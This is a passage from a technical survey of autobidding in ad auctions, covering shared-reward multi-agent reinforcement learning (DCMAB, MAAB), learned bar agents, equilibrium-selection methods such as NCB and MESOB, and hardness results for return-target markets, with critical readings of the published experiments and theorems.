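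Splitting ties solves the problem that budgets caused for uniform bidding. In the earlier ten-bidder market, nine bidders with $1 each lost their own slots because of a shared slot they could not afford, and liquid welfare was $1.19 out of a possible $10.01. Suppose the shared slot consists of 1,000 small ones. The program gives the nine bidders a multiplier of about 0.083, at which they tie for all the small slots. Each bidder pays a total of 92 cents for about 111 small slots and 8 cents for its own slot, which uses up its budget. Liquid welfare and revenue are both $9.

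Liu and colleagues prove that revenue is always at least half of the most that any mechanism could collect from the same advertisers. That maximum equals the maximum liquid welfare, so liquid welfare is also at least half of its maximum, and the worst-case factor is still 2. If no budget binds, all multipliers are 1 and no value is lost. The prices are unique, so the platform doesn't have to worry about which equilibrium the market reaches.

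An advertiser cannot gain by misreporting its budget or target if the others report truthfully. This holds only if the platform does the bidding, because an outside firm that sets its own bids could still save money on slots with little competition, as in any first-price auction. The platform can also let each agent adjust its own multiplier, using only its own values and whether it won, instead of solving the whole program at once. In this decentralised version, the shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of auctions.

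The guarantees assume that the platform predicts values correctly. Errors matter more here than in a second-price auction, where the price is often far enough below the bid to offset them. An advertiser with a multiplier of 1 pays the full predicted value of everything it wins. If the predictions for those slots are 20% too high on average, it pays $1.20 for every dollar of value, which is 20% more than its target allows.

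## Training agents on a shared reward

A platform that runs its advertisers' agents can also change the reward it trains them on, without changing the auction. If an agent's reward is the value its own advertiser wins, it learns to take slots from other agents whenever it can afford them. If the reward includes the value all advertisers win, the agent can increase its reward by leaving a slot to a rival that values it more, but it no longer works only for its own advertiser.

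*Real-Time Bidding with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2018) compared the two kinds of reward on data from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Taobao had too many merchants to train an agent for each, so the researchers sorted them into three clusters by sales and trained one agent per cluster. Each agent could adjust its merchants' hand-set bids by up to 90% in either direction. The system, DCMAB, ran in a simulation built from three hours of auction logs. The table shows the merchants' sales in yuan.

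| Bidding | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set bids | 231 | 817 | 4,299 | 5,347 |
| Each agent rewarded for its own cluster's sales | 1,590 | 4,763 | 11,845 | 18,199 |
| All agents rewarded for total sales | 1,185 | 698 | 17,617 | 19,501 |

The shared reward raised total sales by 7% but cut cluster 2's sales by 85%, to less than its merchants had earned with hand-set bids. The merchants spent their whole budgets either way, so those in cluster 2 paid about as much for a seventh of the sales. The gain in total sales is less certain than cluster 2's loss, because the gain was about 1,300 and the two totals had standard deviations of 757 and 1,144 over four runs.

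A shared reward can lead agents to sacrifice some advertisers and reduce the platform's revenue. In the two-agent experiment by Wen and colleagues, agents with a shared reward kept their bids low and cut that revenue by more than half. The researchers, who describe uncoordinated bidding as a tragedy of the commons, designed a scheme called MAAB to limit both problems.

### A share of the total that depends on the bid

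After each auction, MAAB adds up the value that all the agents won and gives agent i this share of it as its reward:

αᵢ = e^(bᵢ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ e^(bⱼ/τ)

Here bᵢ is the agent's bid and τ is the temperature, a number the platform chooses. This formula, called a softmax, turns any set of bids into shares that add up to 1, with larger shares for higher bids.

Suppose two agents bid 4 and 2 for a slot, and the slot is worth 10 to the higher bidder.

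| Temperature τ | Reward of the winner (bid 4) | Reward of the loser (bid 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 6.22 | 3.78 |

At a temperature near zero, the winner keeps nearly all of the reward, as in ordinary competition. At a very high temperature, all agents get equal shares, so each does best by making the total as large as possible. In their experiments, Wen and colleagues set the temperature τ to 4 and allowed bids from 0 to 5.

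The 2018 trial in Alibaba's search auctions had already combined a private and a shared reward, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the published description gives no weights for the two. In MAAB, τ controls the mix.

Because each agent's share of the reward grows with its bid, the rule also rewards losing agents for bidding high. With τ at 4, the losing agent in the example gets 3.78 if it bids 2 but would get 2.69 if it bid 0. In a second-price auction, the higher losing bid costs its advertiser nothing and raises the winner's price from 0 to 2. Wen and colleagues want this effect because it supports the platform's revenue, but the rule then rewards an agent for making another advertiser pay more.

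### The two-agent theorem

Wen and colleagues also prove a theorem about τ. Two agents bid once for a slot that agent 1 values at v₁ and agent 2 at a lower v₂. The proof compares the best that agent 2 can hope for if it loses with the best it can hope for if it wins. If it ties with agent 1, which wins ties, it gets half of v₁. If it wins, it gets a larger share of the smaller value v₂, and that share is largest when agent 2 bids the maximum and agent 1 the minimum. Losing is at least as good for agent 2 if

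v₁/2 ≥ v₂ ÷ (1 + e^(−D/τ)),

where D is the difference between the highest and lowest allowed bids. This always holds if v₁ is at least twice v₂. Otherwise it requires

τ ≥ D ÷ (−ln(2v₂/v₁ − 1)).

The threshold in the published theorem is the reciprocal of the one given here, which follows from the proof. If the agents' values are 10 and 8 and bids range from 0 to 5, τ must be at least 9.8, but the published formula gives 0.1. With τ at 4, agent 2 could get 6.2 by winning and only 5 by losing, so it would still try to win. At this τ, the condition holds only if agent 2's value is at most 64% of agent 1's.

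The corrected theorem still only weakly supports the reward rule, because its proof assumes that agent 1 makes whatever bid is best for agent 2. If agent 1 chooses its own bid, it bids the maximum, since that gives it the largest share and the model has no payments or budgets. Agent 2 then cannot outbid it, so at any temperature the slot goes to the agent that values it more. The conflict that τ is meant to resolve arises only when agents pay for slots and can run out of money, so the evidence for the rule has to come from experiments.

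### Bar agents

The agents in these experiments had budgets, and their reward counted value but not payments. Low prices still helped them by making their budgets last longer. When the reward does count payments, agents have a more direct reason to hold prices down. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated two agents bidding for pollution permits on behalf of two refineries. When both were rewarded for their joint profit, they learned to drive the average permit price to zero. In the theoretical analysis in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), two sellers who maximise their joint profit also set their ad bids to the minimum, which saves them money without losing them any customers.

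The simplest countermeasure in MAAB is a fixed bar. During training, an agent that bids below the bar gets no reward for that auction. But a low bar does little for revenue, and a high one makes agents bid too much for slots they hardly value. MAAB therefore pairs each bidding agent with a bar agent, which learns where to set the bar:

1. Both see the same information, namely the remaining budget, the value of the slot and the time left.
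2. The bidding agent chooses a bid and the bar agent chooses a bar. Only the bid enters the auction.
3. If the bid is at or above the bar, the bidding agent receives its share of the total value, and the bar agent receives the price paid in the auction. Otherwise neither receives anything.

A bar agent gains from pushing bids up, but loses its reward if it sets the bar above what its bidding agent will bid. In an episode that Wen and colleagues plotted, the bars stayed below the bids and rose and fell with them. Each bar agent earns the auction price even if its own bidding agent lost, so it also gains from pushing up losing bids, because they set the price.

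The platform removes the bars after training. A reserve price, by contrast, applies in the live auction and can leave a slot unsold.

Wen and colleagues compared the different kinds of bar in a simulation with unequal budgets. The ranges are standard deviations.

| Bar | Welfare index | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104.0 ± 3.3 | 99.6 ± 18.2 |
| Fixed at 1 | 104.5 ± 1.4 | 114.3 ± 17.1 |
| Fixed at 4 | 99.3 ± 0.4 | 164.9 ± 1.3 |
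| Learned | 103.9 ± 1.2 | 134.6 ± 8.2 |

The learned bars raised revenue by 35% with no clear change in welfare. The fixed bar of 4 raised revenue much more but lowered welfare. The comparison includes no fixed bar between 1 and 4, so it doesn't show whether a fixed bar of 2 or 3 would have done as well as the learned bars.

### From millions of advertisers to three agents

Wen and colleagues could not train a separate agent for every advertiser either. They grouped advertisers by goal, which gave one group each for clicks, purchases and items added to shopping carts. Each group has a "mean agent", which sets an average bid for the group once per time step, or once a minute in the simulation. An individual advertiser's bid is then

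group's average bid × (advertiser's value for the slot ÷ group's average value),

with the ratio capped at 3. If the average bid is 2 and a slot is worth one and a half times the group's average value to an advertiser, that advertiser bids 3.

Below the cap, every advertiser in a group therefore has the same bid multiplier relative to its value. Since misallocation comes from gaps between multipliers, grouping removes most of it within each group, whatever reward the agents are trained on. The simulation mainly tests whether three large groups can coordinate. It doesn't show what would happen if thousands of agents with their own multipliers shared a reward. Jin and colleagues found that more agents made learning harder. When they raised the number of clusters from 4 to 30, total sales fell because many agents bid high early and ran out of money.

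### Offline results

The main simulation used Alibaba search auctions from six hours of 18 November 2020, with nearly 400 ads competing for each slot. Agents had budgets but no return targets, so the results don't show whether MAAB would stop agents from using slack in such targets to overbid. In the unequal setting, the click group had the largest budget and, judging by the results, the purchase group had the smallest.

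Wen and colleagues measured welfare by dividing the value each group won by the most it could have won, then adding up the three percentages. The ranges in the table are standard deviations over three runs. "Competitive" agents were rewarded only for their own group's value, and "fully shared" agents for the total.

| Budgets | Training | Clicks | Purchases | Carts | Welfare index | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
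| Equal | Competitive | 27.8 | 41.3 | 35.0 | 104.1 ± 0.8 | 86.8 ± 1.2 |
| Equal | Fully shared | 27.3 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 104.3 ± 2.3 | 66.9 ± 10.2 |
| Equal | MAAB | 28.0 | 41.8 | 35.5 | 105.3 ± 1.3 | 80.6 ± 3.2 |
| Unequal | Competitive | 35.3 | 29.2 | 35.1 | 99.6 ± 0.6 | 85.0 ± 2.9 |
| Unequal | Fully shared | 30.7 | 35.3 | 37.0 | 103.0 ± 2.4 | 52.9 ± 12.4 |
| Unequal | MAAB | 31.3 | 33.5 | 38.6 | 103.4 ± 0.7 | 69.0 ± 3.6 |

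With equal budgets, MAAB's welfare gain over competitive agents is 1.2 points, which could easily be chance with only three runs. With unequal budgets the gain is 3.8 points, well outside the variation between runs, which again points to crowding out. But revenue fell by 7% with equal budgets and by 19% with unequal ones.

MAAB produced about the same welfare as the fully shared reward but more revenue. Advertisers as a whole therefore paid more for roughly the same value, 20% more with equal budgets and 30% more with unequal ones. Much of the combined effect of the reward rule and the bars is to return to the platform some of the money that advertisers kept under the shared reward.

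Training the agents raised welfare far more than sharing the reward did. Hand-set bids reached a welfare of 64.5. Agents trained individually against hand-set bids reached 101.0 with equal budgets and 97.0 with unequal ones. Training them against one another, still with competitive rewards, added about 3 points in each case. A platform that has not yet trained its agents alongside other learning agents could therefore gain about as much from doing so as from sharing the reward, without training any agent to serve a rival's advertiser.

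A separate test varied the temperature without any bar agents, again with unequal budgets and with shorter training. At τ = 2, welfare was 101.2 and revenue 74.8, compared with 99.6 and 79.3 for competitive agents and about 102 and 57.5 for fully shared rewards. So a low temperature achieved part of the welfare gain from shared rewards while losing fairly little revenue.

The welfare index also gives one percentage point of all possible clicks the same weight as one percentage point of all possible purchases, whatever they are worth. Suppose that all the clicks on offer are worth $1,000 to advertisers and all the purchases $200. A scheme that gives up 10% of the clicks to gain 15% of the purchases raises the index by 5 points, even though advertisers lose $100 worth of clicks and gain only $30 worth of purchases. When every group gains, total value rises whatever the weights. But in the unequal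 setting the click group lost, so whether total value rose depends on prices that the paper does not report.

### The live test

Wen and colleagues also ran MAAB on 1% of Taobao's display advertising traffic from 30 January to 3 February 2021. The baseline was agents trained on competitive rewards, and they scaled its results to 100 to keep the real figures confidential.

| Measure | Competitive | MAAB | Change |
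|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 31.4 | 32.9 | +4.8% |
| Purchases | 48.2 | 50.3 | +4.4% |
| Carts | 20.4 | 21.4 | +4.9% |
| Welfare index | 100.0 | 104.6 | +4.6% |
| Revenue | 100.0 | 96.1 | −3.9% |

Welfare rose by 4.6% and revenue fell by 3.9%, so advertisers paid about 8% less per unit of value. This is stronger evidence than the simulation in one respect, because each of the three groups gained between 4% and 5%, so the result holds however one weighs clicks against purchases. Since spending fell, the gains did not come from agents using more of their budgets.

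But the test lasted only five days, and the paper gives no daily figures or margins of error. It also doesn't explain how the researchers separated the auctions and budgets of the two versions. If both kinds of agent bid in the same auctions, part of MAAB's gain could have been taken from the other agents. Even with perfect separation, a five-day test on 1% of traffic cannot show how advertisers would adjust their budgets once their agents bid differently.

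The platform gives up 3.9% of revenue now for better results that may persuade advertisers to spend more later. Finding out whether they do would take a much longer test. Until then, the platform has a reason to lower the temperature or raise the bars, and advertisers cannot observe either change.

### The agent's duty to its advertiser

An advertiser who gives an agent a budget and asks for as many clicks as possible would expect the agent to pursue that goal. Suppose a slot is worth 10 to this advertiser and 11 to a rival. An agent trained to maximize the total value to all advertisers will leave the slot to the rival, even if its own advertiser could have afforded it. Total value is 1 higher than if the advertiser had won, but the advertiser loses a slot worth 10 and receives no compensation.

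The advertiser may get something back, because the other agents leave it the slots that it values most. In the live test each group came out ahead on average, but many advertisers within a group could still have lost, and a shared reward doesn't limit how much any one of them can lose. In the simulation with unequal budgets, the click group won 11% less under MAAB than under competition. That loss may be defensible, because the group's large budget had earlier won it slots that others valued more, but the click advertisers had put up that money to buy clicks. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that full cooperation may sacrifice some advertisers, and warn that this could harm the market in the long run.

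Ordinary reports would not show the sacrifice, because they list the slots an agent won and not those it gave up. To find out whether cooperation makes an advertiser worse off, the platform has to compare the advertiser's results with those in a market where all the agents compete. Giving a competitive agent to only a few advertisers would not answer the question. Those advertisers would probably do better because the remaining agents would still be holding back for them, which is why every advertiser would like all agents except its own to cooperate.

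A parallel project at Taobao tried to build protection for advertisers into the training. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Cooperative Bidding Games for Multi-Objective Optimization in e-Commercial Sponsored Search*, combined two bids for each ad:

bid = a × (bid for the ad's own goal) + (1 − a) × (bid for total sales).

A neural network sets a, between 0 and 1, for each auction. For example, if the competing ads would all bring similar sales, it can give most of the weight to their own goals, because total sales hardly depend on which ad wins. The formal problem also includes a revenue floor, to rule out collusion on low bids, and a minimum result for each ad. The system is trained to raise both total sales and the score of whichever group is doing worst.

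The table gives scores from a simulation of one day's auctions, where 100 is the result of a method that optimises each ad separately. The scores reward value and penalise changes in cost.

| Method | Total sales | Click ads | Sales ads | Cart ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCMAB | 106.7 | 96.6 | 106.4 | 99.4 |
| Bids for own goals only | 105.3 | 104.9 | 106.4 | 107.8 |
| Bids for total sales only | 112.4 | 101.3 | 109.9 | 103.2 |
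| Combined bids | 111.6 | 106.2 | 107.2 | 112.9 |

DCMAB raised total sales but left click and cart ads worse off than under the baseline, although here it had trained only on sales, which was the wrong goal for those ads. The last two rows are a better guide to how protecting these ads affects the total score. Adding the ads' own goals lowered the total score by less than one point, and raised the scores of click ads by about 5 points and of cart ads by about 10. Combined bids also beat bids for own goals alone in every column, so some sharing can help all groups, at least in this simulation. On a second day, adding the ads' own goals lowered the total score by more, about 4 points.

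Guan, Wu and colleagues also report gains for both individual goals and total sales in live tests on Taobao. Their formal problem sets a minimum for each ad, but training doesn't enforce it because the training scores cover whole groups of ads. A platform that wants to promise such a minimum would have to check each advertiser's results and move any advertiser below the minimum back to a more selfish agent.

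### When some bidders don't share

When a cooperative agent leaves a slot to an advertiser who bids by hand or through an outside firm, that advertiser won't necessarily do the same in return. Guan, Wu and colleagues include the sales of advertisers who bid by hand in their total, which protects those advertisers from the platform's agents but gives them no reason to hold back their own bids.

Theoretical results on partial cooperation are mixed, and most concern traffic, where drivers choose routes and slow one another down. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) studies a simple case in which each driver uses a single road and delays grow in proportion to traffic. If a fraction α of drivers care about everyone's delay, the price of anarchy is at most (4 − 2α)/(3 − α), which falls steadily from 1.33 when nobody cooperates to 1 when everybody does. But *Partial Altruism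 is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2020) proves that when delays can rise very steeply, a mix of selfish and altruistic drivers can have a worse price of anarchy than selfish drivers alone. Neither result carries over directly to ad auctions, but the later one is a reason not to assume that the benefit grows in proportion to the share of agents that cooperate.

The experiment by Jin and colleagues gives the closest evidence from ad auctions. They switched clusters one at a time from hand-set bids to agents rewarded for total sales. The total rose at each step, from 5,347 yuan to 9,004, 14,569 and 19,501. Since each step also replaced hand-set bids with a learning agent, the figures don't isolate the effect of cooperation. A single cluster can also lose most of its sales while the total rises. Cluster 2's sales fell from 7,088 yuan to 698 when cluster 3 switched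 from hand-set bids to an agent.

### What recent systems train for

Recent live systems mostly train each agent for its own campaign. BidFlow learns from the conversions that each campaign wins. Yang and colleagues tested it at Kuaishou, where it now runs across the company's live-streaming ads. *PRO-Bid* (2026) describes a seven-day test on a large e-commerce platform. The agents maximised each advertiser's value within its own budget and cost targets, and met those targets 6.18% better than the existing system. Systems described as "multi-agent" don't necessarily coordinate advertisers either. In *AdCoEvo* (2026), the agents are specialists that make different kinds of ad-delivery decisions on different timescales.

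Low bids can remain a problem even without a shared reward. In PlatformBid's test with rare conversions, a group of Decision Transformers paid on average only 63% of their target cost per conversion when they competed with agents of nearly the same design. Yang and colleagues compare this to the collusion that Wen and colleagues found, although each agent in PlatformBid's test was rewarded only for its own campaign. A platform may therefore need some protection against low bids even if it never trains its agents to cooperate. Yang and colleagues liken PlatformBid's floor price to MAAB's fixed bar and leave learned bars for later work.

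Other researchers let each agent keep its own goal and coordinate the agents in other ways. Guan, Zhang and colleagues change which members of a group bid. Mou and colleagues steer the agents towards a better equilibrium, and they tested their method against MAAB.

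## Selecting a better equilibrium for all bidders

Under a shared reward, an agent has to give up slots that its own advertiser could have won. If a market has several equilibria, a platform that runs every agent can instead steer them to the equilibrium with the highest welfare. Each agent then still does the best it can for its own advertiser, given the other bids. This works only if the equilibria differ in welfare and the platform can find a good one.

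### How far apart equilibria can be

In *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (2017), Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues study second-price auctions in which each agent has a budget and bids its value times a single multiplier of at most 1. In equilibrium, every agent either spends its whole budget or bids its full value. One of their markets has two equilibria with very different welfare.

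| | Budget | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | $1 | $100 | $2 | $99 | $0.01 |
| Bidder 2 | $2 | $1 | $200 | $99 | $1 |
| Bidder 3 | $0.01 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |

In the good equilibrium, bidder 1 bids its full values. Its $2 bid for slot 2 makes bidder 2 spend its whole budget on that slot, which keeps bidder 2's multiplier at 0.01. Bidder 2 then bids only a cent for slot 4, so bidder 3 can just afford it, and total value is $10,399. In the bad equilibrium, bidders 1 and 2 swap roles, so bidder 2 bids its full value of $1 for slot 4. Bidder 3 can buy only 1% of the slot with its one-cent budget, and total value is $499.99.

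Liquid welfare is $3.01 in both equilibria, because every bidder wins more value than its budget.

Multiple equilibria may be uncommon. In experiments on random markets with at most ten bidders and 14 slots, Conitzer and colleagues found them very rarely. They also found that, in small markets modelled on real auctions, an adaptive bidding algorithm did better if it started from the multipliers of a computed equilibrium. However, the integer program that computes these equilibria is far too slow for a real platform.

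Some markets have only one equilibrium, so there is no better one to select. If agents must use up their slack, the two-slot market in which bidder 1 spends its slack on bidder 2's slot has only the bad outcome. First-price auctions with budgets have a single market-clearing equilibrium, and *Computing Multi-Slot First-Price Pacing Equilibria at Scale via Entropic Smoothing* (2026) describes a solver that reaches it on a production workload.

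Selecting the best equilibrium can also fail to improve the worst-case guarantee. In *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies*, Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian (2026) analyse first-price auctions in which utility maximisers without budgets each choose one multiplier. Some of these markets have no equilibrium. For those that do, the price of anarchy, which uses the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability, which uses the best, are both e/(e − 1), or about 1.58.

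### From a two-level problem to one multiplier per agent

Nash Equilibrium Constrained Bidding (NCB), the method of Mou and colleagues at Alibaba, is for value maximisers with budgets and no return targets. It starts from a problem with two levels:

maximise the total value won by all agents

subject to each agent's bids winning it as much value as its budget allows, given the others' bids.

The constraint contains an optimisation problem for every agent, and each problem depends on the solutions to the others. With 1,000 agents and 70,000 slots, there are 70 million bids to choose.

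Each agent in a second-price auction can bid optimally with a single multiplier, so the 70 million bids reduce to 1,000 multipliers. The inner problems also simplify because an agent that cares only about value keeps raising its multiplier kᵢ until it has spent its budget Bᵢ or reached a cap A. These two cases therefore describe every equilibrium.

The next step is to write "one or the other" as a smooth equation. Let Cᵢ be the agent's spending, x = Bᵢ − Cᵢ its unspent budget and y = A − kᵢ its distance from the cap. NCB requires

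hᵢ = x + y − √(x² + y² + ε) = 0,

where ε is a tiny number that keeps the function smooth. Without ε, squaring both sides of x + y = √(x² + y²) leaves xy = 0, so at least one of the two must be zero, and neither can be negative. If an agent has $3 unspent and is 4 below the cap, h is 7 − 5 = 2. If it has overspent by $3, h is 1 − 5 = −4. A positive h thus means that the agent is holding back, and a negative one that it has broken its budget.

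The auction also needs smoothing, because a small change in a bid can switch the winner. NCB gives each agent a chance of winning that rises steeply with its bid, and sets the price at a weighted average of the other bids. Mou and colleagues justify this by noting that on real platforms, rules such as frequency caps keep the highest bidder from always winning.

The algorithm then works with the function

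L = Σᵢ (Rᵢ + λᵢhᵢ − (ρ/2)hᵢ²),

where Rᵢ is the value agent i wins, λᵢ is an adjustable weight and ρ is a fixed penalty. It alternates between two updates:

1. Change all the multipliers in the direction that raises L until L stops improving.
2. Replace each λᵢ with λᵢ − ηhᵢ, where η is a step size.

If an agent is spending less than it could, the second update lowers its λ, so the next round of the first update favours a higher bid. If it has overspent, λ rises and the next round favours a lower bid. The algorithm computes certain totals once per slot, so the work for each step is proportional to the number of agents times the number of slots.

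This procedure requires data on every slot in advance. For live bidding, Mou and colleagues therefore run it on past periods and train a neural network to predict the resulting multipliers from the slots so far. The network then resets each agent's multiplier 96 times per budget period, or every 15 minutes if the budget is daily. If the algorithm picks different equilibria on similar days, the network will tend to predict their average, because training minimises the squared error, and that average is probably not an equilibrium.

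### What selection changes for three agents

In the three-agent market mentioned earlier, total value is 36.462 in one equilibrium and 38.368 in the other, and all three agents exhaust their budgets in both.

Part of the difference comes from the eighth slot, which agent 1 values at 4.92 and agent 2 at 2.55. In the worse equilibrium, agent 2's multiplier is almost twice agent 1's, so their bids are nearly equal and agent 2 wins the slot 58% of the time. In the better equilibrium, agent 1 bids about 5.00 against agent 2's 2.19 and almost always wins.

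If every slot went to the agent that values it most, total value would be 40.80. Moving to the better equilibrium recovers 44% of the loss. Much of the rest can't be recovered because agent 3 values several slots more than any other agent does but has only 4% of the money.

In the better equilibrium, agents 1 and 3 gain, but agent 2's value falls 17%, from 17.77 to 14.70, for the same spending. Agent 2 cannot improve on this by changing its own bids, but its advertiser would prefer the other equilibrium. Selecting the better equilibrium therefore also makes one advertiser worse off, even though every agent still works for its own advertiser.

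### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Mou and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point, which is a point that meets a condition the best solution of a constrained problem normally satisfies. Other points can satisfy it too. For example, when maximising x subject to x² = 1, the only candidates are 1 and −1. The condition is 1 + 2λx = 0, which holds at 1 with λ = −½ and at −1 with λ = ½, so −1 is a KKT point although it is the worse candidate.

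NCB has the same structure, with as many equations as multipliers, so its equilibria are typically isolated points, like 1 and −1, with no nearby equilibrium to compare them with. Under the proof's condition on the equations, suitable weights λ exist at every equilibrium, so every equilibrium is a KKT point. Convergence to a KKT point therefore does not guarantee that the algorithm has found the better equilibrium. The value term in L may pull the search towards good equilibria, but only experiments can show how often it does.

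The theorem also assumes that the first update runs until L is exactly stationary, and that each agent's spending responds more to its own multiplier than to all the other multipliers combined. Mou and colleagues justify the second assumption by arguing that most advertisers compete with only a few others. It is still a strong assumption in a second-price auction, where an agent that wins comfortably pays the runner-up's bid. Its spending therefore changes with small changes in the runner-up's multiplier but not in its own.

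If this assumption held everywhere, a market could have only one equilibrium. Suppose there were two, and take the agent whose multiplier differs most between them. In the equilibrium where its multiplier is lower, the agent is below the cap, so it must be spending its whole budget. Moving to the other equilibrium raises its multiplier by at least as much as any other multiplier changes. By assumption, its own increase affects its spending more than all the other changes combined, so it would spend more than its budget, which an equilibrium doesn't allow. The three-agent market has more than one equilibrium, so it must violate the assumption somewhere.

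### The test with 1,000 agents

Mou and colleagues tested NCB in the AuctionNet simulator with 1,000 agents and 70,000 slots, using ten random seeds. Exploitability in the table is the most any one agent could gain by changing its bids, as a share of total welfare. Compliance is how often the equilibrium condition holds to within 5%.

| Method | Welfare | Exploitability | Compliance | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
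| Agents trained separately | 4722.5 | 16.6% | not reported | 5130.2 |
| DCMAB | 4761.6 | 13.8% | not reported | 5009.4 |
| Earlier equilibrium-selection method | 4836.2 | 14.5% | not reported | 5110.4 |
| MAAB | 4880.1 | 15.7% | not reported | 4854.5 |
| NCB, ρ = 10 | 5572.3 | 14.0% | 66.18% | 4670.4 |
| NCB, ρ = 20 | 5302.5 | 13.4% | 71.35% | 4942.7 |
| NCB, ρ = 50 | 4979.9 | 9.8% | 76.71% | 5291.3 |
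| NCB, ρ = 80 | 4832.3 | 6.3% | 78.25% | 5327.3 |
| NCB, ρ = 100 | 4692.5 | 5.2% | 80.14% | 5478.5 |

With the lowest penalty, welfare is 14% higher than under MAAB, which rewards agents with a share of the total value. But welfare falls each time a higher penalty brings the agents closer to equilibrium. At a penalty of ρ = 80, it is 1% lower than under MAAB, and at ρ = 100 it is even slightly lower than when agents are trained separately. Much of the 14% gain therefore seems to come from relaxing the equilibrium condition rather than from picking a better equilibrium.

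The revenue results support this. Agents below the cap spend their whole budgets at equilibrium, so revenue should hardly depend on ρ. Yet it is 15% lower at ρ = 10 than at ρ = 100, which suggests that many agents leave money unspent at ρ = 10. They hold back, as agents with a shared reward do, and advertisers pay 0.84 per unit of value, compared with 0.99 under MAAB and 1.17 at ρ = 100.

In theory, the penalty ρ shouldn't affect the outcome this much. If the updates converge, the weights λ enforce the equilibrium condition exactly, whatever the value of ρ. The strong dependence on ρ means the tested bids had not reached an equilibrium, either because the updates stopped early or because the neural network's predictions were inexact.

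NCB's most convincing result is at ρ = 50, where welfare is 2% higher than under MAAB, revenue is 9% higher, and exploitability is 9.8% instead of 15.7%. The welfare gain is small but, given the variation between seeds, probably not due to chance. NCB beats all the other methods on both welfare and exploitability at penalties of 20 and 50. Mou and colleagues state that it does so for penalties from 10 to 50, but at 10 DCMAB has slightly lower exploitability.

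Two of the measures are hard to interpret. Compliance is supposed to be a share of runs, but ten runs can't produce 66.18%, so it may be a share of agents instead. The formula for exploitability doesn't state that an agent must stay within its budget when it changes its bids. If agents can exceed their budgets, the 5.2% figure overstates the incentive to deviate. If they can't, 5.2% is still a large gain for one agent, about 52 times what the average agent wins.

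A more direct test of selection would hold the tolerance fixed, start the algorithm from many different sets of multipliers, and compare the welfare of the equilibria it finds. If welfare is close to 4,700 in all of them, this market has little to gain from selection. Mou and colleagues don't report how many equilibria the market has.

### Setting the trade-off openly

Instead of treating equilibrium as a requirement and then relaxing it, a platform can weigh it against welfare from the start. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MESOB*, do this for a service that recommends bids to advertisers. Their method, developed at Amazon, looks for the bidding policy that minimises

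λ₂ × exploitability − λ₁ × welfare,

where the platform chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂. To handle many advertisers, it uses a mean-field approximation. Each advertiser faces the overall distribution of bids and click rates, not particular rivals, so the size of the problem doesn't grow with the number of advertisers.

Guo and colleagues prove that, if the optimisation is almost exact, the method finds the equilibrium with the highest welfare as λ₁/λ₂ approaches zero, and the least exploitable of the welfare-maximising policies as the ratio grows without limit. In practice they use gradient descent, which, like NCB, can stop at a worse solution.

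They simulated second-price auctions with five bidders each, in which a click was worth $2 to every advertiser and click rates were 20%, 40% or 60%. Their welfare measure adds the logarithms of clicks, sales per dollar of advertising, and revenue. With the equal weights they used, spending cancels out, because

log(sales ÷ spending) + log(spending) = log(sales).

High prices therefore do not reduce welfare as measured here. As weight shifted from equilibrium to welfare, clicks rose by about 5%, while sales per advertising dollar fell from roughly 11 to 6 and the publisher's revenue nearly doubled. When λ₁ and λ₂ were equal, the policy's recommended bid for ads with the highest click rate was $2.50, which was more than the click was worth.

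The simulation assumes that advertisers follow the recommendations. The more weight the platform gives to welfare, the more an advertiser can gain by ignoring them. A platform that uses such a method should therefore report separately what advertisers receive and what they pay, and check that its welfare measure doesn't hide a transfer between advertisers and the platform.

### Why return targets rule out a general guarantee

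NCB covers only budgets. In second-price auctions with return targets, every equilibrium reaches at least half of the best possible welfare, so any equilibrium is within a factor of 2 of the best one. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that guaranteeing any constant factor below 2, even 1.99, is NP-hard. No fast algorithm can do it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. It is also NP-hard to decide whether a market has any equilibrium that reaches, say, 51% of the best possible welfare.

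The proof turns a known hard puzzle into an ad market. In the puzzle, called label cover, each point in a network must receive one label from a list, and each link between two points accepts only certain pairs of labels. It is NP-hard to tell networks where some labelling satisfies every link from networks where no labelling satisfies more than a tiny fraction of them. The market imitates the puzzle as follows:

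1. Each possible label of each point has its own agent. A multiplier at the cap means "chosen", and one close to 1 means "not chosen".
2. All the agents for one point place the same very high value on a shared slot. If two of them had high multipliers, the winner would pay far more than the slot is worth and miss its return target. At most one label per point can therefore be chosen.
3. Further agents work as logic gates. To reverse a signal, for example, the first agent sets the price of a slot that the second agent wins. A high multiplier makes the slot expensive, so the second agent has no slack and its multiplier stays near 1. A low one makes the slot cheap, and the second agent's multiplier rises to the cap.
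4. Each link has an agent that wins a slot worth about 1. The gates make this slot cost about 1 if the chosen labels satisfy the link and almost nothing if they don't.
5. The link's agent also competes for a second slot, which is worth 1 to a rival and almost nothing to itself. If it has slack from the first slot, it takes the second one too.

The last step repeats the two-slot example of overbidding from slack for every link. A satisfied link adds about 2 to welfare and an unsatisfied one about 1, and the other agents' values are too small to matter. With 1,000 links, the best equilibrium has welfare of about 2,000 if some labelling satisfies them all, and little more than 1,000 if every labelling leaves nearly all of them unsatisfied. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 1.99 of the best equilibrium's welfare could tell the two cases apart, and so solve the puzzle.

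Finding an equilibrium is easy in these markets, so the difficulty lies entirely in selecting a good one. The result for revenue is stronger, because even guaranteeing revenue within any constant factor of the best equilibrium's revenue is NP-hard.

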